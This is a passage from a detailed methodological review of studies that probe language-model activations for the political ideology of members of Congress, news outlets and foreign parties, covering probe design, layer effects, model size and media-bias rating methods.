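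This matters because members of Congress have recognisable writing habits. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, writes "wk" for week and "cmte" for committee. A probe could learn to associate these abbreviations with Republicans and classify his other tweets correctly without using their political content. A probe that recognised every author would reach an AUC of 1. Kim and colleagues' data don't have this problem because each lawmaker appears only once.

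Political content clearly contributes to the signal, since several of the components Tam found in it, described below, correspond to political themes. But the curve could partly show the depth at which a probe can recognize the author. Putting all of an author's tweets in the same fold and refitting the probe at every layer would test this. If the AUC at layer 18 stayed near 0.93, author recognition would be a minor concern. Testing on members who first joined Congress after the training tweets were written would be stricter, because it would also rule out recognition of a particular week's events.

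### The gap between the probe and the difference of means

Tam also tried a simpler direction at layer 18, from the average activation for Democratic tweets to the average for Republican ones, but its AUC was only 0.715. Tam takes the lower score as a sign that this direction misses most of the signal and that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions.

The gap does show that the difference of means is a poor detector here, but a single dimension could produce the same gap. Suppose each activation consists of just two numbers:

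x₁ = party + n

x₂ = n + e

Party is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. *n* is something non-political, such as the length of the tweet, and *e* is a small error. Both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1.25 for *n* and 0.47 for *e*. Only x₁ differs between the parties on average, so the difference of means uses x₁ alone and gets an AUC of about 0.71. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels *n* and raises the AUC to about 0.93. Both AUCs almost exactly match Tam's, although party enters the example only once, as a single number.

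A trained probe can learn to subtract irrelevant variation, while a difference of means cannot. One way to test Tam's interpretation would be to correct for this variation by using

Σ⁻¹(μ_R − μ_D),

where μ_R and μ_D are the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each party. If this direction did as well as the probe, irrelevant variation would account for the gap.

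Tam's better evidence for several components comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of reusable directions, called features. It had 32,768 features and used 64 at a time. At layer 18, a party classifier that used only these features had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the original activations. By the final layer, both AUCs were about 0.94. Tam suggests that partisanship starts out spread over many directions and becomes concentrated in fewer in later layers. That is plausible, but the 0.024 gap at layer 18 is small and could also mean that the autoencoder rebuilt the middle layers less accurately.

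Five of the ten features with the most weight in the layer 18 classifier have a recognisable political theme. One responds to attacks on the Biden administration over matters such as the tax authority and immigration, and the thirty tweets that activate it most are all Republican. Another responds to tweets about voting rights and democracy, and its top thirty are all Democratic. A third feature in the top ten responds to heated rhetoric from either party, and its top thirty split 16 to 14. The probe's direction therefore seems to combine several topics and styles, and is not obviously a pure measure of ideology.

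### Separate probes for economic, civil and other views

A left–right score can also combine views that need not go together. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted separate directions for four pairs of concepts: economic equality and markets, globalism and nationalism, liberty and authority, and progress and tradition. They had GPT-4o write roughly 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, then probed eight open models from four families.

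In Llama3-8B, linear probe accuracy began to climb at about the fifth layer and was high from the middle layers on. This profile is close to Tam's, even though GPT-4o wrote the texts. The representations of statements on opposite sides of an issue almost overlapped in the early layers and moved apart in later ones. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other model families.

Hu and colleagues also report that Llama3-8B separates some concepts only in deep layers. The directions for economic equality, a left-wing concept, and authority, a right-wing one, had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. If early layers do mix these concepts, a single left–right probe there might combine views that the model separates later.

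This conclusion is uncertain because the two figures come from a technique that takes the largest source of variation between paired statements, without using the labels to check that it is political. In an early layer, that variation could come from wording or length. The technique was also the least accurate of the three compared, averaging 84 percent in this model, against 92 percent for the difference of means and 96 percent for linear probes. The gap between the last two is only 4 percentage points, so the large gap that Tam found between them isn't inevitable for political text.

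### Why the middle layers might carry the score

Kim and colleagues note that researchers have often "speculated" that middle layers encode high-level concepts. A more specific explanation is based on how information about a named person reaches the last token.

In the prompt about Elizabeth Warren, the token "Warren" on its own could refer to Warren Buffett or Earl Warren. Attention heads in the early layers can combine it with "Elizabeth", and the MLPs can then add what the model has stored about the senator, such as her party and her views. Later heads move some of this information to the last token, "that". A head can move only what earlier layers have computed, so if the model needs eight layers to assemble the facts about Warren, a head in layer 3 can't move them to the last token.

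Several findings fit this account. Tam's AUC starts near chance at the last token and rises over about 14 layers. What the model has to produce next also seems to affect what information reaches that token, since Nourji's probes did worse when the model had to reverse the letters of a name. By contrast, adding "The leaning is" after a statement improved Hu and colleagues' probes more than the other additions they tried, perhaps because the next word then depends on the statement's politics.

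None of this evidence directly traces how the score gets from the name to "that". If this explanation is right, a probe at the last token of the name should succeed several layers earlier than a probe at "that". Researchers could test this by fitting probes at both positions. They could also block attention from "that" to the name, one layer at a time, and see when the score disappears from "that". If blocking layers 10 to 20 removed the score and blocking the first few layers did not, that would be strong evidence for the explanation. The probing studies of legislators have reported neither experiment.

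### Why plots of heads and of the residual stream differ

Plots of single heads show a hump in the middle layers, while Tam's plot of the residual stream rises and then stays high. This is mostly a result of how the network adds things up. For a fixed direction θ in the residual stream, the score after layer ℓ is

θ·r(ℓ) = θ·r(0) + the sum of θ·(output of layer k) for k = 1 to ℓ.

Information that a head writes to the residual stream in layer 15 is still there in layer 30, unless a later layer cancels it. A probe on the stream in layer 30 can therefore predict ideological positions accurately even if the heads in that layer add no information about them. A probe on one of those heads uses only that head's 128 numbers, which may concern grammar or punctuation.

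An attention head can copy information that is already in the residual stream, so high probe accuracy in a late head isn't evidence that the model computes a politician's position there. For example, the probe on head 25 in layer 29 of Vicuna reaches 0.850, but that head may add nothing that earlier heads had not already written to the stream.

Nourji and Tam both studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Nourji found the best heads in the middle-to-upper layers, and Tam's curve levels off from layer 14. These results are consistent, though the studies used different inputs and labels. Probing the attention heads and the residual stream on the same 552 prompts would give a cleaner comparison.

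### Readable is not the same as used

A rising curve in a layer plot shows roughly where a probe can first read the ideological information at the chosen token, which in Tam's data is mostly between layers 5 and 14. A plateau shows that the information remains readable in later layers. The plot, including its highest point, does not show where, or whether, the model uses the information to choose its words. Testing that requires an intervention.

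A probe can be accurate at a layer where changing the activations has little effect on the text. Tam chose layer 18, although the probe is slightly more accurate at the deepest layer. A change at the deepest layer would have no later layers to act on it, while a change at layer 18 could affect the text through many later layers. Similarly, head 5 in layer 26 of Llama-2 is the model's seventh most accurate, yet when Kim and colleagues intervened on heads from layer 22 onward, the slant of the output hardly changed.

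The same readable signal can also affect one model's output more than another's. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained as a chat assistant. Adding the same partisan features at layer 18 necessarily shifted the probe's score by the same amount in both versions, because that shift depends only on the angle between the feature and the probe. But the text became clearly partisan mainly in the version without chat training. Zhang likewise found that intervening on the heads with the most accurate probes had strong effects on some tasks and weak or inconsistent effects on others. Probe accuracy is a reasonable way to choose which heads to test, but researchers still have to intervene on those heads to learn how they affect the output.

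## How accuracy changes with model size

The effect of model size on the accuracy of these probes is unknown. The layer and head results for legislators all come from small models, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger ones. No published study appears to have fitted ideology scores across several sizes of one model family, or on any model with 70 billion parameters or more.

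The published correlations don't isolate the effect of model size on accuracy, because the models also differ in other ways. The table gives the correlation for the best attention head in each of the three models Nourji probed.

| Congress | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106th (1999–2001) | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 107th (2001–2003) | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.798 |
| 108th (2003–2005) | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.809 |
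| 116th (2019–2021) | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |

Llama-3.1 ranks first and Qwen-2.5 last in all four tests. The tests aren't independent, because the three earlier Congresses share many members, but the order is probably not due to chance. Size is also unlikely to explain it, since Llama-3.1 is only slightly larger than Llama-2. However, Llama-3.1 is a generation newer, and Meta trained it on far more text. On members of the European Parliament, the same three models range from 0.415 to 0.667, so training seems to matter a great deal among models of nearly the same size.

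*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several sizes of one model family, but it measures what the models write rather than probing their activations. The models took a political test while playing invented people. Qwen2.5-72B's answers covered 36.7 percent of the political map, compared with 14.0 percent for a smaller Qwen2.5 model. A model could play a wider range of people without a probe on its activations ranking members of Congress any more accurately.

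### Places, dates and facts

The closest early evidence comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who fitted the same probes to three sizes of Llama-2. The table gives R-squared on held-out names at a layer 60 percent of the way through each model.

| What the probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
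| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rises with size in every row, and the largest gains are for headlines and obscure places in New York, the two categories where the 7B model did worst. The gain for world places is small and depends on the measure. Gurnee and Tegmark also calculated the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. That share was 7.1 percent for both the 7B and the 70B model.

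They found the same upward trend in Pythia, an older model family, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But Pythia did much worse than Llama-2, which they attribute to Pythia's training on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) extended the world-places test to many more families and again found better results in larger models. However, BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size.

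These results are relevant to probes of legislators' ideology because a model must have stored something about a place to locate it from its name, and the same is probably true of legislators. They also suggest that comparing model sizes across families can mislead.

A newer study tests stored facts more directly. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, such as which branch of the US military someone served in. The statements cover 37 kinds of fact, including political party. With a million labelled examples, the error (1 minus the AUC) fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 in the largest, with 72 billion. It roughly followed

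E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22),

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size therefore cut the error by about 14 percent. In four other families, a doubling cut it by between 7 and 24 percent.

Larger models also needed fewer labels. The probe on the smallest model took 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while the probe on the largest took 240. Wu and Wei combine both effects in one formula for *D* labels:

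E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · 3400 / (3400 + D√N).

With 276 labels, the number of lawmakers in each training half, this gives an AUC of about 0.57 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.68 for a 72-billion one. With unlimited labels, the figures would be 0.90 and 0.94. Legislator probes learn faster, since 276 lawmakers are enough for a correlation of 0.85. Wu and Wei's task is harder because each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the answer, and their probe reads every layer and has far more weights. Still, a larger model's legislator probe might do better mainly because it needs fewer examples, with the activations containing only slightly more information about ideology.

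### Difficulty and ambition

Probes for problem difficulty are closer in design to the Congress experiments. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) probed 60 models using 500 problems per dataset and took the best Spearman correlation across layers and token positions. The difficulty ratings came from human results for competition maths and programming, and from language models' results for school maths. The table covers the general-purpose chat models in two families.

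| Model | Competition maths | Programming | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.504 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.860 | 0.734 | 0.533 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.549 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.851 | 0.612 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.841 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.847 | 0.629 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.849 | 0.616 | 0.504 |
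| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.850 | 0.720 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.880 | 0.698 | 0.527 |

Probe accuracy rises steadily with model size on all three tasks for the Llama models. For the Qwen models, accuracy on the difficulty of competition maths doesn't rise until the largest model, and accuracy on school maths doesn't rise at all. Someone who tested only the 1.5B, 7B and 32B Qwen models would conclude that size makes no difference on competition maths.

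Across all the models, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between the correlation and 1. For competition maths the exponent was 0.045, so a model ten times larger has a gap about 10 percent smaller. Model size accounted for 40 percent of the variation in the log of the gap for competition maths, but only 12 percent for school maths. These results are evidence of how noisy a size curve can be with 500 examples. They are less informative about ideology, because a model can judge a problem's difficulty from its text but has to recall a legislator's views.

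*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It probes seven models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters for concepts such as ambition and democracy in short passages. The table gives the accuracy of the ambition probe at layer 15, first on the full activation and then on only 80 of its dimensions. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Model | Full activation | 80 dimensions |
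|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 89% | 82% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 91% | 83% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91% | 80% |

A model sixteen times larger gains 2 points of accuracy with the full activation and loses 2 with the reduced one. The task leaves little room for improvement, because averaging Llama-3's initial word vectors, before any layer has processed them, already gives 87 percent. Model size might also matter little when probing for the slant of openly partisan text, but it probably would matter when the probe has only a backbencher's name.

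Accuracy can also jump with model size instead of rising smoothly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed Pythia models for associations set up within the prompt. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters stayed near chance, while all those with at least 1 billion ended at accuracies between 0.65 and 0.71. If probe accuracy for ideology followed the same pattern, every model in the published legislator studies could already be above the size at which accuracy jumps.

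### What a larger model could add

The best reason to expect a real gain in accuracy from larger models is that they can retain more facts that appear rarely in their training text, including facts about obscure legislators. Even a small model's training text contains a great deal about Elizabeth Warren, but the model may have stored only the party of a one-term House member from a safe seat, or nothing at all. Buckmann and colleagues likewise found that their regressions for counties and companies improved consistently as models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

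It is less clear whether obscure names would gain the most. In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, New York places had the largest relative gain in R-squared as model size increased. Godey and colleagues found that larger Pythia models were more accurate on every continent, but that their errors were more unequal across countries. These results are compatible. If the error falls from 2 to 1 for a famous place and from 4 to 3 for an obscure one, both errors fall by the same amount, but the obscure place's error goes from twice the famous one's to three times. A larger model might therefore place backbenchers much more accurately than a small one does, but still much less accurately than it places a well-known politician such as Warren.

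### Gains that may come from the method

Larger models also have wider activations. The residual stream has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7b and 8,192 in Llama-2-70b, so a probe on the larger model's stream has twice as many weights. Godey and colleagues tested whether width alone explained their results by joining each activation to a copy of itself. Accuracy fell slightly, and they concluded that width alone was not the explanation.

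Duplicating the activation is a weaker control than it looks, because with ridge regression it is exactly equivalent to halving λ. The probe can split each weight equally between the two copies, which gives the same prediction for half the penalty. Unlike a genuinely wider activation, the duplicate gives the probe no new directions. Reducing all the models' activations to the same number of dimensions is a better control.

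Probing single heads mostly avoids this problem in Llama-2, where each head has 128 numbers at every model size. But the 70B model has 5,120 heads and the 7B model has 1,024, so the 70B model's best head is more likely to have scored well by chance. If no head had any predictive value, the best of 5,120 would be expected to reach a correlation of about 0.16, against 0.14 for the best of 1,024. Among good heads, where sampling error is a little over 0.01, the extra choice would add perhaps 0.005, which still matters if the real difference between two models is only 0.01 or 0.02.

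### How much room is left

Because the parties are far apart, even a large improvement in accuracy within each party raises the overall correlation only slightly. With two perfectly separated parties of equal size, raising the within-party correlation from 0.42 to 0.62 would raise the overall correlation by only 0.05.

Noise in the scores sets an upper limit. Suppose a share *R* of the variance within a party reflects real differences in position and the rest is estimation error. A probe that read every position perfectly would then have a within-party correlation of √R with the published scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 within each party and a typical standard error of 0.05 (an assumed figure), then

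R = 1 − 0.05²/0.12² ≈ 0.83,

which gives a within-party limit of about 0.91 and a total of about 0.98. Researchers could replace the assumed error with the published bootstrap estimates for DW-NOMINATE. Unless the true errors are much larger, random noise is not what holds the current probes at 0.83 to 0.88.

Systematic errors are a bigger problem. A larger model that has read more about Ilhan Omar might place her further from her published score. ChatGPT's answers suggest how large these errors could be. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, three complete rounds of 5,151 comparisons between senators produced scales that correlated with one another at 0.997 or more, so random variation in the answers can't explain why the scales matched DW-NOMINATE much less closely within each party. The within-party correlations from that study and from O'Hagan and Schein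 average about 0.76. If probes on larger models levelled off at that within-party level, the overall correlation would be about 0.94.

A model could reach a within-party correlation above √R by memorising the published scores, including their errors. Such a correlation would therefore be a warning sign of memorisation, not evidence that the model understood Congress better.

### A fair test of size

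Qwen2.5 would be a good family to test, since it has seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A researcher could run it as follows:

1. Give every model the same names in the same prompt, and use the same training and test halves.
2. Record the residual stream at the same relative depths, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, so that larger models don't get more layers to choose from.
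3. Reduce each activation to its first 50 principal components, computed from the training half only, and repeat with 25 and 100.
4. Choose the depth and the penalty on the training half.
5. Report the within-party correlation for Democrats and Republicans, and separately how often the probe gets the party right.
6. Refit the probe on 35, 70, 140 and 276 lawmakers. If the gap between two sizes closes as the training set grows, the larger model mainly needed fewer examples.
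7. Split the results by how well known the legislators are.

For the last step, Wikipedia page views would be a convenient measure of fame. Counting names in the training text would be more direct, and Pythia's training text is public. Godey and colleagues searched an extract of it for country names and found that errors were smaller for places in countries mentioned more often. They did not count the places themselves, because a search for the Swiss town of Fully would also match the English word. Searching for legislators' names would cause the same problem for those with famous namesakes, such as Al Green. The largest Pythia model also has only 12 billion parameters, so Pythia could supplement Qwen2.5 but not replace it.

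One Congress may have too few members to divide each party into thirds by fame. Each group has about 92 members, and a correlation among 92 people varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Comparing models on the same people removes some of that noise, and adding members of earlier Congresses, counting each person once, would remove more.

The power laws from the other tasks give a rough idea of the effect to look for. Starting from 0.854 at 7 billion parameters, Lugoloobi and Russell's exponent predicts 0.868 for a model ten times larger. The exponent Wu and Wei fitted to Qwen2.5 predicts 0.912, if it carries over from AUC to rank correlation. Only the larger gain would be clear in a single Congress. If the gain appeared mostly among little-known members, the likely cause would be that the larger model had stored more about them. If accuracy improved as much for Warren and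 her most famous colleagues, that would suggest the larger model arranges familiar facts in a way that makes them easier to recover with a linear probe.

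## Carrying the probe from legislators to news outlets

A probe that works on held-out legislators could be relying on something only legislators have, such as a party or a published voting score. News outlets have neither, so Kim and colleagues applied their legislator probes, with the weights unchanged, to 400 US news outlets. The predictions correlated with the outlets' slant ratings at 0.72 to 0.80. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the quality of the ratings.

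### How raters score an outlet

The ratings came from Ad Fontes Media, a US company that charts news sources by reliability and political slant. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, at least three analysts rate every article: one who identifies as left-leaning, one as centrist and one as right-leaning. They score the article separately, then compare scores and discuss large disagreements. The company averages their scores for each article, then combines the article scores into a score for the outlet.

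*Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ad Fontes analysts score articles from −42 (left) to +42 (right). They consider the political positions an article advocates, the language it uses about opponents, and what it leaves out. If their scores still span more than eight points after discussion, a second panel takes over. A web or print source needs at least 15 rated articles, which Ad Fontes chooses for prominence rather than at random.

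The outlet's score is a weighted average in which articles far from zero count for more. Ad Fontes keeps the exact weights secret. Suppose an outlet has 12 articles at 0 and three opinion pieces at +20. A plain average gives +4, but if the opinion pieces counted triple, the outlet would score +8.6. In a response that Poynter (2023) published, Ad Fontes explains that a few strongly right-wing articles moved the Wall Street Journal to the right, although most of its rated articles showed little bias. The podcast The Joe Rogan Experience sat closer to the middle than the Journal. An outlet can score near zero because it reports straight news, takes a centrist line, mixes strong views from both sides, or doesn't cover politics.

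Two other services publish similar ratings. AllSides uses editorial panels and "blind" surveys, in which members of the public rate articles stripped of everything that identifies the outlet. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, in force since January 2025, uses a weighted formula. An outlet that favours regulated markets (−2.5), is strongly liberal on social issues (−7.5), leans left in its reporting (−5) and runs neutral editorials (0) scores about −4.25, or "left-center".

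| | Ad Fontes Media | AllSides | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | −42 to +42 | −6 to +6 | −10 to +10 |
| Raters | Balanced panels of at least three | Balanced panels, usually of six to nine; survey respondents | Researchers, with one editor who has the final say |
| Material | At least 15 articles for web and print | Home page, headlines and articles | At least 10 headlines and 5 stories |
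| Combination | Average that gives extreme articles more weight | Weighted panel average; survey average across political groups | 35% economic views, 35% social views, 15% news balance, 15% editorials |

### How closely the ratings agree

Media Bias/Fact Check's entry on its rival, *Ad Fontes Media*, describes the Ad Fontes chart as "generally within the ballpark" of its own ratings. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) provides some indirect numerical evidence of this agreement. Its annotators scored 15 articles from each of eight outlets, and the outlet averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the Ad Fontes scores and 0.92 with the Media Bias/Fact Check scores, which were available for only seven of the outlets.

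If two scales correlate at *a* and *b* with a third, their correlation with each other must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

That gives a range from about 0.75 to almost 1 here, excluding the one missing outlet. The two services evidently agree on these outlets, but eight outlets are too few to estimate how well the services agree on 400.

Measures based on audiences give similar results. *DomainDemo* (2025) scores about 129,000 web domains by who shares them on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans), and cnn.com scores −0.13. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) describes these scores as agreeing closely with the ratings of AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check.

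Raters can agree on the order of outlets without agreeing on their positions. *FrIdéo* (2026) built a left–right scale for French outlets and compared it with Media Bias/Fact Check's labels for 15 of them. The Spearman correlation was 0.918, but only six outlets got the same label on both. In the US, Media Bias/Fact Check rates Fox News 8.0 out of 10, while Ad Fontes rates it 11.24 out of 42. Dividing each score by its scale's maximum gives 0.80 and 0.27.

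### The transfer test

Kim and colleagues took Ad Fontes scores for the 400 most popular outlets and rescaled them from −1 to +1. They describe the original scale as having five points, but Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) uses a scale from −42 to +42. It is unclear whether they had the full scores or coarser categories.

In the prompt for news outlets, the user's turn is "Generate a statement from a news source in the United States." The outlet's name appears only at the start of the assistant's reply, as in "Fox News reported that". The prompt for politicians included the name twice and mentioned 2019, but both prompts end in "that".

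For each outlet, the researchers averaged the predictions of the 32 heads that had best predicted legislators' scores. They used no outlet ratings to fit the weights or choose the heads.

| Model | Held-out legislators | News outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.885 | 0.720 |

With 400 outlets, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.05, so even Vicuna's result is about 14 standard deviations above zero.

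Vicuna is the most accurate model on legislators and the least accurate on outlets, so accuracy on held-out members of Congress is evidently a poor predictor of how well a probe transfers. Several of Vicuna's best heads are in late layers and may encode information more specific to politicians. Scoring each head separately on the outlets would show whether the late-layer heads are the ones that fail.

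The paper also gives two different figures for Llama-2 on US news media, 0.798 in the main text and 0.765 in an appendix that compares the result with those for political parties abroad. It doesn't explain the difference. Both figures support the same broad conclusion, but the comparison between models is less certain, because at 0.765 Llama-2 would be level with Mistral.

### Why this is better evidence than held-out legislators

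A probe trained on some members of Congress can do well on held-out members by using party, home state or cues in the name, because both groups share these features. But these features are little help in estimating the ideology of a news outlet such as Reuters.

The model's training data may well have included the outlets' slant ratings, or at least descriptions of Fox News as conservative. Language models do learn such information. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) tested whether GPT could label an outlet's bias from its web domain alone, with Media Bias/Fact Check as the baseline. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) used GPT-4o to label British and American outlets for which it had no Media Bias/Fact Check rating. GPT-4o was allowed to abstain, and labeled only 307 of about 2,100 outlets. In a random tenth of these labels, every one either matched AllSides and Ad Fontes or marked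 a sports outlet as having no political bias.

For the legislator probe to work on news outlets, Llama-2 must have information about the outlets' slant and encode it at least partly along the direction it uses for legislators. Memorised ratings are therefore not enough to explain the transfer. If the model stored them along an unrelated direction, the probe would not recover them, however exact they were. Tests on held-out legislators check only whether the model has the relevant information, not whether it encodes outlets and legislators along a shared direction.

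The shared direction could still be narrower than ideology. Llama-2 might associate Fox News with Republicans, just as it associates Rand Paul with them. The ratings fit this reading, since Otero and colleagues define the left–right categories by the policy positions of current US elected officials. The heads could also encode the likely topic of the coming statement. For example, a conservative senator and a conservative website may both be likely to bring up the border.

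The probe could also have reached its correlation of 0.80 by roughly sorting outlets into left, centre and right, with some mistakes. As with two equal parties in Congress, a probe that put every outlet in the correct half of the ranking and ordered the outlets within each half at random would score about 0.75. If it did the same with thirds, it would score about 0.89.

**Names that state their politics.** Some outlets give their slant away, such as The American Conservative. Suppose a share *q* of the outlets have telling names, half at each end of the ranking. If the probe placed those perfectly and guessed the order of all the others, its correlation would be

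ρ = 1 − (1 − q)³.

If a tenth of the outlets have names that reveal their political leaning, this gives a correlation of only 0.27. Reaching 0.80 would require such names for about 41 percent of the outlets, which is implausible for a list of popular news sources. These names probably raise the correlation somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

### Order carries over better than distance

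The predictions cover a narrower range than the ratings, which spread over much of the scale from −1 to +1. In Kim and colleagues' plots, Llama-2's predictions lie roughly between −0.4 and +0.4, Mistral's between −0.2 and +0.6, and Vicuna's between −0.2 and +0.4. Mistral's and Vicuna's ranges are also centred above zero.

Neither problem affects Spearman correlation. If every prediction were 0.1 plus 0.3 times the outlet's rating, the correlation would be 1, but an outlet rated −0.3 would get a prediction of +0.01, slightly right of centre. If the ratings averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, R-squared would be 0.45. Kim and colleagues report no R-squared for the outlets.

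The change of prompt can explain the shift. If it moves every activation by the same vector δ, then

θ·(x + δ) = θ·x + θ·δ,

so every prediction moves by the same amount. The narrower range could mean that outlets really are less partisan than legislators along this direction, or that a single mention of the name brings less information to the end of the prompt. It could also come from the rescaling, because nothing makes 0.5 on the Ad Fontes scale equivalent to 0.5 in DW-NOMINATE. The Fox News figures show that even two human ratings of the same outlet needn't match in this way.

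A simple repair would be to fit a constant and a multiplier for the averaged prediction on about 20 outlets, then measure R-squared on the rest. This would leave the order of the outlets unchanged. A high R-squared would mean that the probe had preserved the relative distances between outlets and that only its zero point and scale were wrong. Until someone does this, a raw prediction of zero shouldn't count as evidence that an outlet is neutral.

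### Carrying congressional phrases to television

Researchers have long tried a similar transfer using words. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a method that Gentzkow and Shapiro had developed for newspapers. They found the 1,000 two-word phrases that most distinguished the parties in congressional speeches from 2015–2016, counted how often each legislator used them, and fitted a penalised linear regression to predict DW-NOMINATE scores from those counts.

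The table gives the model's Pearson correlations. The newspaper result is Gentzkow and Shapiro's own, which Dutta and colleagues cite.

| What the phrase model predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|
| DW-NOMINATE scores of held-out legislators | 0.849 |
| Slant of newspapers, as rated on the website Mondo Times | 0.40 |
| Slant of 250 television segments, as rated by three research assistants | 0.225 |
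| Slant of television segments from an earlier study, with human labels | 0.119 |

In Congress, this model does about as well as the activation probes, but it transfers far worse. The two transfers are very different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that activations capture ideology and words don't.

The phrase model rated about 800 words of television without being given the channel. The probe was given only the outlet's name, but it could use everything Llama-2 had learned about that outlet's reputation, so it never had to detect slant in a piece of news.

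The phrase model also had to score single segments, while Ad Fontes scores describe whole outlets. Averaging makes a large difference. If a method correlates at *r* with the slant of one segment, and its errors are independent, then averaging *k* segments of the same slant raises the correlation to

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k).

Starting from 0.225, twenty segments would reach 0.72, the same as Vicuna's result for outlets. In practice the segments would share some errors, since a phrase that misleads the model in one segment will mislead it in others. This appears to matter, because the newspaper figure is only 0.40 even though Gentzkow and Shapiro limited that comparison to papers with at least 25,000 mentions of the phrases.

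The main weakness is probably the vocabulary, because politicians in a debate and presenters on television express the same slant in different words. A method that compares each cable segment's word choice with that of broadcast news reached 0.819 on 224 of the segments. GPT-4o, which read each segment and scored it, reached 0.92 on all 250. It did just as well on segments that aired after its training cutoff, so memory of the broadcasts doesn't explain its score. A language model can therefore find the slant in the text, but nobody appears to have tested whether the legislator probe can.

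### Three missing controls

Kim and colleagues did not fit a probe directly to the outlets, so their results don't show how much the transfer loses. If a direct probe reached only 0.82 on held-out outlets, the legislators' direction would contain nearly all the information about slant that a linear probe can find, whereas 0.95 would mean that it misses much of that information. An even more interesting test would be to fit a probe only to outlets and apply it to legislators. That probe could not have learned from legislators' party labels, so if it could rank Democrats by ideology, the shared direction would have to carry more than party.

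A second control would use outlets whose names don't reveal their slant. To find them, the researcher could ask people who had never heard of an outlet to guess its slant from its name, then drop every outlet for which the guesses beat chance. Little-known local outlets would also help, because ratings of them are less likely to be in the model's training data. *DomainDemo* has audience scores for many, including news9.com in Oklahoma City (+0.30) and wickedlocal.com in Boston (−0.39). The comparison should be between outlets in the same state, because otherwise the probe could predict that an Oklahoma station's audience leans Republican from its location alone.

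The most demanding control would give the model an outlet's articles without the outlet's name, as AllSides does with its survey respondents. A researcher could take 15 articles per outlet, all published after Llama-2's training cutoff, and delete the outlet's name, the bylines and any slogans. The legislator probe would score each article, and the average would be the outlet's score. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they ran a probe token by token over essays the models wrote. The probe scored passages defending abortion rights as liberal and passages opposing abortion as conservative, but the researchers judged these results by eye. The scores for news articles could be compared with ratings. A high correlation would mean that the direction responds to political content itself, while a correlation near zero would suggest that the 0.80 came mostly from what Llama-2 had stored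 about famous names.

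## Parties and legislators outside the United States

Kim and colleagues applied their US probe, without refitting it, to 411 parties in other countries, and its predictions correlated with the parties' left–right scores at 0.531. Nourji fitted new probes to members of the European Parliament, and the best heads reached between 0.415 and 0.667. Both results are well below those for Congress, but only Kim and colleagues tested whether the US direction works abroad, because Nourji's probes could use any direction that fitted the European data.

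### Scores from party programmes and European votes

The party scores come from the Manifesto Project, which has analysed the election programmes of more than 1,000 parties in over 50 countries since 1945. Coders put each sentence into one category. The codebook, Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), has one category for favourable mentions of countries that have a special relationship with the party's own, such as Britain's former colonies, and another for anti-imperialism.

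The project's standard left–right index, Rile, is

Rile = R − L,

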